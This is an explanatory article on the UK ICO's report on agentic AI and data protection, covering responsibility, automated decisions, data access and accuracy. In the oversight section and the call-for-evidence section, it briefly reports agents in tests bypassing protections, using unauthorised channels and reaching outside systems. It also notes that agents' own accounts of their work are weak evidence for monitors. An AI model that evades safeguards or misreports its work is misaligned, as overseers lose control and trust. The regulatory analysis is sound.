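# The UK Information Commissioner's Office report "Tech Futures: Agentic AI"

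## What the report is and how it fits the ICO's AI and biometrics strategy

*Tech Futures: Agentic AI* is a report on AI agents and data protection, published on 8 January 2026 by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's regulator for data protection and freedom of information. It examines AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human direction, for example by searching the web, opening a customer's file or making a payment. It covers how existing law applies when these systems handle information about people, where organisations are likely to have problems, and four possible futures for the next two to five years.

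The ICO uses its Tech Futures series for technologies that pose complex and high-risk privacy problems. Earlier volumes covered neurotechnology (2023), genomics (2024) and quantum technologies (2024).

### The regulator and the law it enforces

The ICO enforces the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), the country's main data protection law, together with the Data Protection Act 2018 and several narrower statutes. It can audit organisations, take enforcement action and bring criminal prosecutions, according to *AI'll get that!* (2026), its press release for the report.

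The regulator has changed its legal form since January. Until 30 September 2026, all its legal powers belonged to one person, the Information Commissioner. On that day they passed to the Information Commission, a body whose executive and non-executive members decide collectively, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's announcement *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 provided for the change and also amended data protection law. The Commission started work under an interim chief executive, Paul Arnold, while the search for a chair continued. Its role and powers are the same as before, and under the Act references in UK law to the Commissioner now mean the Commission, as the ICO's *The Information Commission* (2025) explains. The regulator still uses the initials ICO, and the cover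 of its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising from 13 November, reads "Information Commission's Office".

Under the UK GDPR, personal data is information about an identified or identifiable living person. The ICO usually calls it "personal information". Processing means doing almost anything with that data, from collecting it to deleting it. The controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and it has most of the legal duties. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf and on its instructions. A dental practice that buys an online booking service is normally the controller of its patients' data, and the company that runs the service is its processor. An AI agent may pass data through one company's model and several other companies' tools, which can make it much harder to tell who has which role.

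Article 5 of the UK GDPR contains seven principles. An organisation must process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently. It must collect the data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them (purpose limitation). The data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what those purposes require (data minimisation). The organisation must keep the data accurate and secure, and must keep it no longer than it needs to (storage limitation). The seventh principle, accountability, requires the controller to be able to show that it has complied with the other six.

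Processing special category data, such as data on health or religion, requires an extra legal condition. Automated decision-making (ADM), in which no human has a meaningful part in a decision about a person, requires further safeguards when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The controller must carry out a written data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. Many organisations have a data protection officer (DPO), who advises on these requirements and monitors compliance.

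Most of these rules depend on an organisation knowing in advance what it will do with the data. An organisation using an agent that works out its own way to reach a goal cannot fully know this, which is why the ICO thought the technology deserved its own report.

### What the ICO counts as agentic AI

Software agents have existed for a long time. A program that reorders stock when supplies run low is an agent in the ordinary computing sense, but it follows fixed steps. Agentic AI, as the ICO uses the term, starts with a large language model (LLM), which is a statistical model trained on vast amounts of language, or with another general-purpose "foundation model". Developers connect the model to things such as databases, a memory, a computer's operating system and ways of acting on the outside world. This is known as scaffolding. The system can then make its own plan for a loosely described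 goal and, if the scaffolding gives it the means, carry out the plan.

The ICO expects such systems to show four capabilities to some extent:

- Perception: working with many kinds of input, including material that nobody prepared for a machine to read.
- Planning, or "reasoning-like actions": dividing a task into sub-tasks and checking for errors. The ICO takes no side on whether the models really reason.
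- Action: using tools, generating and running code, dealing with people or with other agents.
- Learning and memory: carrying corrections and a user's preferences over into later tasks.

Systems can be more or less agentic, depending on what their developers have connected them to. One of the main findings in the ICO's executive summary is that a system's design and architecture also affect how data protection law applies to it. One of the ICO's examples of poor implementation is an agent connected to a database that it does not need for its task.

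The ICO describes shopping in more detail than any other use. Early agents already search for a product within a customer's budget and present the options. With permission, they could also pay and arrange delivery. Later versions might check with the customer's financial agent whether a large purchase fits the month's budget, wait for a sale, and negotiate the price with the seller. In an office, an agent might take an employee's IT complaint, ask questions, try a fix and learn from the result. The UK Government is exploring agents for some public services by 2027, starting with employment guidance. It hopes eventually to automate chores such as changing an address on the electoral register or finding a new GP after a move.

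The ICO is more cautious about these prospects in the report than in its press release. In the press release, the ICO describes agentic commerce as "set to become a mainstay of people's busy lives". In the report, it says only that agentic commerce could become standard in the long term, and the executive summary describes many use cases as unproven or still in development.

The report does not cover limited, task-specific agents that cannot learn new approaches, including chatbots that vendors market as "agents" but that are not connected to outside tools. It also leaves out artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical systems that match or exceed human performance at every task, and any existential risk from it. *Data protection and privacy risks*, the chapter with most of the legal analysis, also excludes job losses, environmental effects, competition, and "collective disempowerment",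 a term that usually refers to people losing their say over society as machines take over its decisions. The ICO says it will follow these issues where they involve data protection. It otherwise leaves them out because they fall outside its remit, not because it has found the risks to be small.

### What legal weight the report has

The report is not binding. The ICO states in the introduction that Tech Futures reports "are not guidance or formal regulatory expectations", and in the closing chapter it calls the contents "early-stage thinking on speculative opportunities and risks".

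An organisation deploying an agent cannot breach the report itself, but much of it restates duties that the UK GDPR already imposes, and those apply in full. For example, the ICO writes that organisations must have a clear purpose for the data an agent uses and must carry out a DPIA where the risk is high, both of which are legal obligations. It also suggests that they could consider technical measures to stop an agent from inferring special category data. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the ICO's formal guidance gives "must", "should" and "could" fixed meanings to separate legal requirements from good practice. It helps to read the January report with the same distinction in mind.

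If a retailer gives its AI customer-service agent the whole customer database because the data might be useful one day, the ICO could act against it under the data minimisation principle, and could have done so before the report came out. It is less clear whether the retailer should also mask personal data before the agent receives it. The ICO says the report does not set expectations, but writes in the chapter on risks that masking, system permissions and transparency notices "are expected as part of good governance practice". This probably means that a company that ignores such measures breaks no rule by that alone, but will need some other way to show that it complies.

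The statutory code of practice that the ICO is preparing on AI and automated decision-making will differ from the report because, as Rijo points out, the ICO takes statutory codes into account when it enforces the law.

### The strategy of June 2025

The report comes from *Preventing harm, promoting trust*, the ICO's strategy for AI and for biometric technologies such as facial recognition. The strategy aims to help organisations use these technologies in line with data protection law, so that people are protected and have more confidence in how the technologies are used. The ICO concludes that public distrust risks holding back adoption. It cites surveys in which 64% of people believed that employers would rely too heavily on AI in recruitment, and in which concern about the use of AI to decide welfare eligibility rose from 44% in 2022/23 to 59% in 2024/25. It also cites low uptake among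 organisations, only 8% of which reported using AI decision-making tools on personal data in 2024. These figures are compatible with the ICO's conclusion, but they don't show whether distrust and low uptake are causally linked.

The strategy has four main aims:

- a statutory code of practice for organisations that develop or deploy AI and ADM;
- public confidence in generative AI, through work with the developers of foundation models on how they use people's data in training;
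- fair use of ADM, above all in recruitment and public services;
- fair and proportionate use of facial recognition by the police.

The ICO launched the strategy on 5 June 2025, according to a summary by Madelaine Harrington and Stacy Young of the law firm Covington and Burling, which Dissent (2025) reposted in *The ICO's AI and biometrics strategy*. They say the ICO prioritised situations where the stakes are high, where the public is clearly worried, and where regulatory clarity can have an immediate effect. Across all of these, it planned to focus on transparency and explainability, bias and discrimination, and people's rights and means of redress.

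Agentic AI was a small part of the strategy, which treated it as an emerging risk that raised questions of accountability and redress. The ICO committed to work with industry to explore the data protection implications over the next two to five years, and to publish a Tech Futures report on longer-term issues such as accountability and redress. It repeats both commitments at the start of the January report. *Our plan of action*, the strategy's programme for 2025/26, puts these in order and adds a consultation. The ICO was to publish the report "before consulting on emerging data protection challenges". The January report was therefore planned as a first step, and the consultation followed nine months later.

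### The promised next steps and their delivery

The report ends with a list of the ICO's planned next steps. By December 2026 the ICO had completed some of them, but not yet those with the most legal consequence.

New guidance on ADM and profiling was already late when the report appeared. The ICO had committed in the strategy to consult on it by autumn 2025. The law firm Slaughter and May's note *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth* records a delay to "Winter 2025/2026", and in the January report the ICO promised only consultations in 2026. The consultation ran from 31 March to 29 May 2026, according to NAVEX's *ICO report agentic AI opportunities and risks*. The ICO had not published the final guidance by mid-November, when it still listed its "forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products" as work to deliver.

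The government must first make secondary legislation that requires the ICO to produce the statutory code. In March 2026 the government was still developing that legislation, according to the ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026), and the ICO was doing preparatory work. The code was still unpublished in November.

Cooperation with other UK regulators has moved faster. It runs through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom. The forum launched its Thematic Innovation Hub in October 2025, before the report came out, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*. The hub offers firms regulatory advice and took agentic AI as its first topic. The ICO had also promised a public output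 from the forum in 2026, and the four regulators published a joint foresight paper on 31 March.

The remaining promises are harder to check. The ICO said it would keep discussing agents in the G7 data protection authorities' working group on emerging technologies, where it had introduced the subject in 2025, but it did not name any planned output. It also invited developers to its Regulatory Sandbox, which supports organisations building innovative products in the public interest. The sandbox was already open, and Biometric Update's *UK ICO plans guidance to build public confidence in AI, biometrics deployments* reports that in May the ICO planned to rebrand and streamline it. The ICO later listed four earlier pieces of work as precursors to its call for evidence, but the industry workshops were not among them, so it is unclear how many took place or what came out of them.

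In January, the Technology and Business Secretaries asked the ICO for a plan to enable safe AI-powered innovation. In its reply of 29 May, the ICO (2026) announced a new AI strategy for 2026/27 and dedicated guidance on agentic AI, an important commitment that was not on the January list.

### The call for evidence and the developers' commitments

The ICO opened a call for evidence on agentic AI on 8 October 2026 to inform that guidance and the statutory code. It asked developers, deployers and legal and technical experts to respond by 20 November. The 37-page document covers six themes: data security, transparency, accountability, ADM, fairness and purpose limitation, and lawful processing. For each theme, the ICO describes the difficulty, sets out its expectations and lists the evidence it wants. Stating expectations is an advance on January, when the ICO declined to give any, although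 the call creates no new obligations.

In *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, Rijo (2026) counted 30 requests for evidence. Eight concern transparency, five each concern data security, accountability and automated decision-making, four concern lawful processing, and three concern fairness and purpose limitation together. A further seven questions cover adoption, barriers and benefits, including whether uncertainty about data protection has delayed or stopped a deployment. The ICO concedes in the call for evidence that "policy alone can't address many of the challenges", and asks for technical and organisational solutions as well as views on the law.

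On the same day, the regulator announced the outcome of two years of scrutiny of foundation model developers. Ten companies had made or committed to make changes to how they handle personal data: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple, DeepSeek, Cohere and Stability AI. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the changes include clearer information for the public, stronger ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher checks on the developers' own safeguards. The ICO had picked eleven companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their UK market share and their use of higher-risk training data. It paused this work with the eleventh, Elon Musk's xAI, after opening a formal investigation into the chatbot Grok.

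The ten companies have only promised some of the changes so far, and the ICO is monitoring whether they keep those promises. The announcement does not certify their compliance. The ICO also says that current training practices still make it hard for developers to comply with UK law, and it has raised the problem with the government.

The statement also said that the ICO had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. In some reported cases, agents had bypassed protections, used unauthorised communication channels and reached outside systems such as those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, responded that autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance". *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) also quotes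 him on "how fast these systems are advancing". Some interviewees for the ICO's January report had suggested that LLM improvement might slow or even stop in the short to medium term.

The report on advertising, which applies existing law to agents in that industry, came out on 13 November, a week before the call closed. As of early December 2026, the ICO does not appear to have published a summary of the responses.

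## Who is responsible when an AI agent uses personal data

### Why organisations stay responsible

The ICO treats an AI agent as a tool. In the chapter on risks, it says that agentic systems will not be conscious or have intentions within the next two to five years, and that they "are not and should not be considered as legal entities". It anticipates that organisations may still try to blame their agents for errors. Under the UK GDPR, a controller or processor must be a person, a company, a public authority or some other body. Software is none of these, so when an agent misuses personal data, a person or organisation behind it has to be responsible.

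Many current agents let whoever deploys them keep control by setting firm limits. For example, a shopper can authorise purchases up to a certain amount and require the agent to ask before spending more, and a company can restrict an agent to particular internal files. But people give agents loosely worded goals in ordinary language, and the ICO expects it to become harder to specify fully what an agent should do. An agent may misinterpret its instructions, and agents that interact with one another might collude. With fewer people watching, mistakes may also go unnoticed for longer.

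The ICO accepts that developers and deployers lack full control over how an agent behaves, but says they still decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to tolerate. On this view, responsibility comes with the decision to use an agent, even if the organisation did not foresee a particular action. Employers are in a similar position, since they cannot control everything their staff do.

This works less well when the deployer cannot judge the risk it is accepting. The ICO says that members of the public are unlikely to know how to apply or update a governance framework, or fix problems in a system that works faster than they can follow. It concludes that suppliers must have good governance in place before the point of sale and make sure that their systems suit their customers and tasks. The same reasoning would apply to a small firm that buys an agent off the shelf.

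The UK GDPR imposes its duties on controllers and processors, and a supplier is not always one of these. A company that runs an agent on its own servers normally processes its customers' data, and so has duties as a controller or a processor. A company that sells software for customers to run on their own machines, and never receives the data, may have none. For that company, the ICO's view on governance before sale is closer to advice than to law.

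### The missing rule for supply chains

In the executive summary, the ICO lists the division of controller and processor responsibilities along the supply chain first among the novel risks, but it says very little about this in the chapter on risks. It writes there that "it will be essential to identify one or more data controllers" and that the obligations of controllers and processors still apply. It gives no rule for telling which companies are controllers and which are processors when an agent passes data between several of them.

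The controller has to find a lawful basis for the processing, respond to people's requests about their data and carry out any data protection impact assessment. A processor is liable for damage only if it broke the rules that apply specifically to processors or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. Each company in a chain therefore has a reason to say it is only a processor.

The ICO returned to the problem under the accountability theme of its October call for evidence. According to Rijo, its most specific request there concerns what developers should tell deployers so that they can set out who is controller and who is processor. This is a sensible place to start, since a deployer cannot work out the roles without knowing what the developer does with the data.

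The ICO made a related point about advertising in November. In *AdTech 3.0*, it says that organisations now depend more on their suppliers to know how data is processed. They need evidence about data sources, purposes, responsibilities and controls, and should not rely on labels or contractual assurances alone. A company that decides what happens to the data is not a processor, even if a contract calls it one.

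### A shopping agent under the UK GDPR

The ICO uses a shopping agent as an example several times but does not work out who its controller would be. The definitions in the UK GDPR suggest an answer for most of the companies involved, but the ICO has not endorsed this application of them.

Suppose a woman asks an assistant on her phone to buy a washing machine. The company that offers the assistant built it on another company's language model. The assistant checks with her bank whether the purchase fits her monthly budget, then negotiates the price with a retailer's sales agent.

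A controller decides why personal data is processed and the essential parts of how, such as which data to use and how long to keep it. A processor can still choose technical details, such as its software. Organisations that make the essential decisions together are joint controllers. They must have a transparent arrangement about who performs which duties, and people can exercise their rights against any of them. An individual who processes data purely for personal or household reasons is outside the UK GDPR.

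| Party | Likely role | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper | None, because of the household exemption | Buying for a business, which would normally make the business a controller |
| Assistant company | Controller, because it decides what the agent remembers and which tools it can use | Acting only on a business customer's instructions, which would point to a processor |
| Model provider | Processor, if it only generates responses for the assistant company | Keeping the conversations to train its own models, which would make it a controller for that use |
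| Bank | Controller of the account data | Designing a budgeting service together with the assistant company, which could make them joint controllers |
| Retailer | Controller of its sales records and of its sales agent's processing | Building shared customer profiles with the assistant company, which could make them joint controllers |

Exchanging data does not by itself make two companies joint controllers. For example, a bank that confirms a balance and a retailer that takes the order each process the data for their own reasons.

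The assistant company could argue that the shopper decides the purpose and that it only follows her instructions. If that were right, nobody would have the controller's duties for this processing, because the household exemption covers the shopper. The argument would probably fail if the company kept her purchase history or ranked the retailers, because those would be its own decisions. It would be stronger if the agent ran entirely on her phone and sent nothing back to the company.

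Responsibility is harder to assign when the agent does something nobody planned. Suppose it reads in the shopper's email that she is pregnant, and mentions this to the retailer's agent to get a discount. Nobody at the assistant company chose to disclose it. The law defines a controller as the person or organisation that "determines" the purposes and means of processing, but here the software worked them out. On the ICO's reasoning, the assistant company is responsible because it released an agent with access to email and freedom to negotiate. This seems the best reading, since otherwise a company could reduce its responsibility by controlling its agent less. But if a flaw in the model caused the disclosure, the company would be responsible for a problem that only the model provider could fix, and might have to rely on its contract with the provider to recover the cost.

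### Automated decisions since February 2026

The controller must also protect people from unfair automated decisions. The rules on this changed on 5 February 2026, four weeks after the January report came out, when section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new rules do not apply retroactively, as Emma Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

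Under the old Article 22, an organisation could make a significant decision by wholly automated means only if the person explicitly consented, a contract made it necessary, or the law authorised it. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026), in *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, describes the change as a move from prohibition with exceptions to permission with safeguards. Organisations can now use almost any lawful basis, including their own legitimate interests, but not the new basis of "recognised legitimate interests", which covers a fixed list of purposes such as preventing crime.

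The rules still apply only to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are made without meaningful human involvement. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Secretary of State can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on which kinds of case count as meaningful involvement and which effects count as significant.

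For a significant decision that is solely automated, the controller must have measures that:

- give the person information about the decision;
- let them make representations about it;
- let them obtain human intervention;
- let them contest it.

Stricter rules apply if the decision relies even partly on special category data. The organisation then needs either the person's explicit consent, or both a contractual or legal ground and a substantial public interest. An agent could trigger these rules without anyone intending it, for example by inferring an illness from a gap in someone's CV and using that inference to rank them.

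The ICO's draft guidance distinguishes human involvement from human intervention, a distinction that Hogan Lovells calls critical. Involvement happens while the decision is being made, and if it is meaningful, the rules on automated decision-making do not apply. Intervention happens afterwards, when someone affected by an automated decision asks for a review. The reviewer needs the authority, competence and discretion to change the outcome. A company therefore cannot use its appeals process to show that its decisions are not automated.

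Hogan Lovells expected the final guidance in summer 2026, but it had not been published by mid-November, so organisations have only the statute and a draft to work from. The statutory code should give more operational detail on transparency, explainability, rights and redress. The ICO said in January that it would also use the code to clarify what it expects of agentic AI.

### A recruitment agent's many small decisions

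In its introduction, the ICO describes a recruitment agent that writes the job description, filters applicants, conducts first-round interviews as a chatbot, books further interviews and gives feedback. The ICO does not apply the rules on automated decision-making (ADM) to this agent step by step, but the statute makes it fairly clear how they apply.

Suppose 400 people apply for a job. The agent rejects 340 of them on their CVs, interviews the other 60 and passes ten to a manager, who hires one. Rejecting an application is a decision about an applicant, unlike writing the job description, and losing the chance of a job is very likely to be a significant effect. No human had any part in rejecting the 390 people who never reached the manager, so the employer must provide all four safeguards for them, however carefully the manager considers the ten finalists.

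Employers already have this problem with simpler tools. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on voluntary conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions, with fewer safeguards than the law requires. Employers most often automated the early filtering of candidates, according to National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools*. The ICO did not audit these employers, so its findings show that the problem is common but do not measure how common it is across the economy.

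The ICO says that employers must apply meaningful human involvement consistently to all candidates within a hiring stage. Having a recruiter review only borderline CVs would not be enough, because the clear rejections would still be fully automated.

With an agent, it may also be hard to say which step was the decision. Suppose the agent notes from a CV that an applicant changes jobs often. It stores this in its memory, asks tougher questions about it in the interview and then ranks the applicant ninth out of ten. The manager reads only the top three files. The steps together excluded the applicant, though no single step did, and the manager had little involvement in that result. The Act refers to "a decision" and does not explain how to divide such a sequence into decisions.

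According to Rijo, the most specific of the ICO's October requests about ADM is for evidence on how logging can support compliant multi-stage decisions. A log of each step would help an employer explain the result and a reviewer find an error, but it would not show which step was legally the decision. Until the ICO clarifies this, the safest course for an employer is to apply the safeguards to any step that can exclude a candidate or seriously reduce their chances.

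### Keeping track of what agents do

All of this depends on the organisation knowing what its agents have done. Some agents already let people watch them navigate a web browser, or describe their actions in a separate window as they work. Organisations can also review logs afterwards. The ICO says records of an agent's decisions would need to be readable, verifiable and accurate. In the October call, it asks for evidence on logs that identify which agent took each action and reveal any tampering.

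The ICO says it is unclear whether people in organisations will be able to monitor a growing number of agents effectively, and suggests that organisations may need supervisor agents. These are separate systems that read and interpret the logs and step in if an agent drifts away from its goal. Several specialised agents may be more accurate than one general agent, but it is then harder to find out what data they used and where they made a decision.

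AI models can solve some hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to oversee. An agent's own description of its work is therefore weak evidence of compliance, and a supervisor agent that relies on such descriptions has the same problem. Independent records of which files an agent opened and what it sent are more useful. Limiting an agent's access can also prevent some harm that monitoring misses, though agents reportedly bypassed protections in some of the incidents that the ICO asked developers about in October.

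DPIAs are meant to identify such risks before the processing starts. Organisations often do them poorly even for simpler systems. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the ICO found many recruitment DPIAs lacked the detail the law requires. A DPIA for an agent also has to cover processing that the agent will partly work out later. Some agents exist only for a single task and are then removed. An organisation could hardly write a DPIA for each of these, so it would probably have to assess them as a group and fix in advance which data and tools they could use.

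Staff may also use agents without permission. The ICO warns that employees who experiment with agents can quickly end up processing personal data in ways that nobody anticipated. Unauthorised use is a problem in two of the four futures in the ICO's *Scenarios for the future of agentic AI*, one where agents are unreliable and one where they work so well that employees quietly use them anyway. The household exemption does not cover an employee's use of customer data at work, and the employer will normally remain the controller even if it does not know about the agent. Mark Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, advises boards to name an accountable owner for every agent they deploy. This is good advice for approved agents, but boards cannot apply it to agents they do not know about.

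### The data protection officer and "DPO agents"

Much of this work would fall to the data protection officer (DPO). The ICO suggests that DPOs and other governance staff set clear limits on how employees use agents, and that DPOs work more closely with the chief information security officer.

The report also describes a possible future in which "DPO agents" would help the human data protection officer (DPO) by looking for new or high-risk processing across the organisation, assessing suppliers and detecting data breaches. The human DPO would manage a team of these agents and concentrate on the riskiest processing. The privacy software company OneTrust has already announced an agent for responding to breaches.

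DPO agents could help check the large amount of activity, but they could make the same kinds of mistake as the agents they monitor, and would need wide access to the organisation's data. The ICO suggests that the DPO could define what DPO agents may do and which systems they can access. This could create a conflict of interest. Under the UK GDPR, a DPO must not have other tasks that conflict with the role, such as deciding how the organisation processes personal data. Someone else would need to make those decisions, or at least review them independently.

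### Whether the law itself needs to change

The ICO holds that existing law applies to agents and that organisations have to adapt to it. Its central finding in *AdTech 3.0* is that LLMs and agentic AI create no new set of data protection requirements for online advertising, though they can change how organisations need to apply the existing ones.

The UK Government is less certain that the existing rules will be enough. In its consultation *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data‑intensive technologies* (2026), which ran from 15 July to 9 September, it asked whether the definitions of controller and processor assign responsibility effectively and will still do so as technology advances. It also asked how organisations define and control the authority they delegate to agents, and how they apply meaningful human involvement to automated decisions. It raised the possibility that a different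 regulatory framework would better suit agentic AI and its supply chains. The results could range from further guidance to "more fundamental reform".

The government has some evidence for its concern, because respondents to an earlier consultation on its AI Growth Lab reported difficulties with roles and responsibilities across supply chains. It also has an economic motive, since it wants the UK to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country and thinks legal uncertainty may discourage companies. However, it asked about gaps in existing protections too, so reform would not necessarily weaken the rules.

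The two positions are compatible. The ICO has to enforce the law as it stands, and it would make little sense to tell organisations to wait for a better one. It also does not claim that the law works well everywhere, since it has told the government about the problems with training foundation models.

The shopping example suggests the current definitions work reasonably well where a company has made identifiable choices about data. Guidance could settle most of those cases. The definitions work less well when an agent finds a new use for data by itself, or when the only person giving instructions is a household user. Parliament could define the controller as whoever offers the agent to the public, and make that role cover everything the agent does with personal data. That would give people someone to hold responsible, but it would make small companies answer for faults in models they cannot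 inspect.

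## What personal data an agent may use and what rights people keep

### Stating a purpose for open-ended work

An organisation must decide why it needs personal data before it collects any. The ICO warns companies that deploy agents against stating a purpose broad enough to cover anything an agent might do, such as "helping our customers". Companies may be tempted to do this, since agents are useful partly because nobody has to decide in advance how they will do a job. But people can learn almost nothing from such a purpose about what will happen to their data, and the company cannot use it to judge which data it needs.

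The ICO recommends specifying a purpose for each stage of an agent's development and use, because each stage involves different data and different reasons for processing it. A lettings company, which the ICO uses as an example when it discusses people's rights, can illustrate this. A developer might train the company's agent on old tenancy records. The company might then use an applicant's payslips to check that he can afford the rent, and later review the agent's work for faults. If each activity has its own purpose, the company can see what processing that purpose covers, check the processing against the law and show evidence that it complies.

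This works well for separating development from use. The company could not keep the payslips to train a new model simply because the applicant had already handed them over. It helps less while the agent is working, because that work is open-ended. The ICO expects that future agents may seek out new personal data, or reuse data collected for another purpose, in ways their developers did not anticipate. An agent could treat even a fairly specific purpose, such as "assessing rental applicants", as a reason to read ten years of someone's social media posts.

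The UK GDPR allows a new use of data if it is compatible with the original purpose. The organisation has to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, how it came to collect the data, how sensitive the data is, what the new use could mean for people and what safeguards exist. People need time to make that judgement, but an agent can find a new use and act on it within seconds. According to Rijo, the ICO asks for real examples of these assessments in its October call for evidence. An organisation could list the uses it has already assessed and make the agent ask before using the data for any other purpose.

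Each purpose also needs a lawful basis, such as consent, a contract or the organisation's legitimate interests. To rely on legitimate interests, an organisation must identify the interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and weigh it against the interests and rights of the people affected. The ICO's most specific request on lawful processing is for evidence of how developers apply this test when they train orchestrator models, which direct the other parts of an agentic system. The test is difficult to apply to these models because an orchestrator may handle almost any task, so its developer can hardly predict how it will affect people.

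### How much access an agent needs

The people and organisations that the ICO consulted disagreed about how much data an agent should be able to reach. Many wanted detailed controls that let a person or organisation choose in advance which data and systems the agent can use for a particular purpose. Some suggested that people might widen this access gradually, once it was clear that the agent worked. Others accepted that controls were important but preferred to give agents a wide range of information from the start. They argued that context helps an agent learn, perform better and give more personal results.

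The ICO's position is closer to the first group's. It says organisations should not give an agent access to data just because it might be useful later, and must have a justifiable reason. It compares this to the principle of least privilege, a security rule that gives each employee or program only the access its job requires. For example, a lettings company's receptionist can open the viewing diary but not the payroll.

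There is still a serious argument for broad access, because the law requires data to be adequate as well as limited, and an agent that sees only half of an applicant's income may wrongly reject him. Some stakeholders told the ICO that a lack of data, systems and tools would significantly limit what agents can do. But better performance justifies more access only if the agent gets better at the stated purpose. An organisation could test this by running the agent with and without the extra data. The company does not need five years of bank statements if three months of them predict missed rent just as well.

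Gradually widening an agent's access as it proves reliable also has a problem, because a reliable agent doesn't necessarily need more data. And when a user gives an agent access to her inbox, she decides for everyone who has written to her that it may read their messages.

Least privilege is easiest to apply to a fixed job. An agent's job changes with each instruction, so its permissions would have to change too. For example, an agent might have access to one applicant's file only for the length of one assessment. The ICO says it is unclear which technical measures will let agents achieve their goals while using data appropriately. Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the ICO does not yet set out detailed mitigations, so organisations have to design their own.

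### A wrong fact about a tenant

In the ICO's lettings example, an agent misjudges whether a potential tenant is reliable because its information is incorrect. An existing system might use only sources the company has approved, but a future agent could search a vast number of data sets by itself and draw inferences from them. The original error and its effects would then be hard to find and correct.

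The ICO does not set out the steps by which an error could spread, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a database records an unpaid court debt against a man who only shares the debtor's name. The agent infers that he is bad with money, gives him a low score and stores both in its memory. It sends the score to an insurer's agent, which refuses to guarantee his rent. When he applies for another flat, a second company's agent finds the refusal and treats it as independent evidence against him. Correcting the original record would leave the inference, the score and the refusal in place.

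The error could also start with the agent. A hallucination is false but plausible information that an AI model makes up. The ICO calls it "cascading hallucinations" when an agent spreads such information to databases and other agents, or carries it through the stages of a decision. If the agent invented an eviction while summarising a landlord's reference, the eviction could spread just as the debt did, with no faulty source to trace it back to. According to Slaughter and May, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, has also warned of errors passing through several decisions before anyone notices.

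The Data Protection Act 2018 defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". The debt clearly meets this definition. "Unreliable tenant" is closer to an opinion, so the applicant may have to challenge the facts behind it, and he needs to know those facts to do so.

People have a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them and to any available information about where the company got it. However, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the company only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search. A company whose agent has spread someone's data across many systems might argue that finding all of it would be disproportionate. This argument should be weak, because the ICO says organisations must design agentic systems from the start so that people can exercise their rights.

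If he proves the mistake, the company must correct it and tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless telling them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The ICO says the technical fix could range from a simple reset of preferences to a more fundamental change in a model. The company would also need to assess him again, since correcting the debt does not change a score the agent has already calculated. These steps are much easier if the company has recorded which source each inference came from.

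The applicant may never use these rights if he does not know that the agent looked him up. An organisation that gets someone's personal data from another source must normally tell that person within a reasonable period of no more than a month. Otherwise, it risks what the ICO calls "invisible processing", which is more likely when agents communicate with each other out of human sight. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the information must also be concise and in plain language, which is hard to achieve for a search across hundreds of sources.

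In the call for evidence, the ICO asks about summaries an agent produces after a task, and about audit trails of what it did and whose data it used. Summaries would mainly help the agent's user, here the lettings company. The applicant would benefit only if the company passed the information on.

Telling a rental applicant how his data will be used may not be enough, because the processing also has to be fair. The ICO explains fairness as not using personal data in ways that are unduly detrimental, unexpected or misleading to the people concerned. An applicant would expect a lettings company to check his income and references, but not to mark him down for an online argument with a neighbour, even if the argument happened and the privacy notice mentioned "online sources".

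### Do language models only predict text?

The ICO says LLMs hallucinate because they predict text and "don't logically deduce findings from the world and through reason". It accepts that some techniques make them more accurate, such as having a model write out intermediate steps or look up documents before it answers, but says the fundamental issue remains.

The first part fairly describes how an LLM produces its output, since it calculates probabilities for the next piece of text and picks from them. The second part is wrong as a general claim about what these systems can do. AI systems built on language models were producing valid proofs well before the ICO's report came out. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians. It wrote its proofs in the language of Lean, a program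 that checks each step. In 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems in ordinary language, and human experts graded the proofs. Every step in a proof has to follow logically from earlier ones, so a system that finds a valid proof has made a valid deduction, even if it did so by predicting text.

The ICO's practical warning still holds, because most facts about people cannot be deduced. An agent has to look up whether a man paid his rent, and if the record is wrong, the agent will get the wrong answer even if its reasoning is correct. There is also no software that can verify a tenancy history the way Lean verifies a mathematical proof.

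Accuracy depends more on whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the information. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it guessed instead of declining. The firm has found large differences between leading models.

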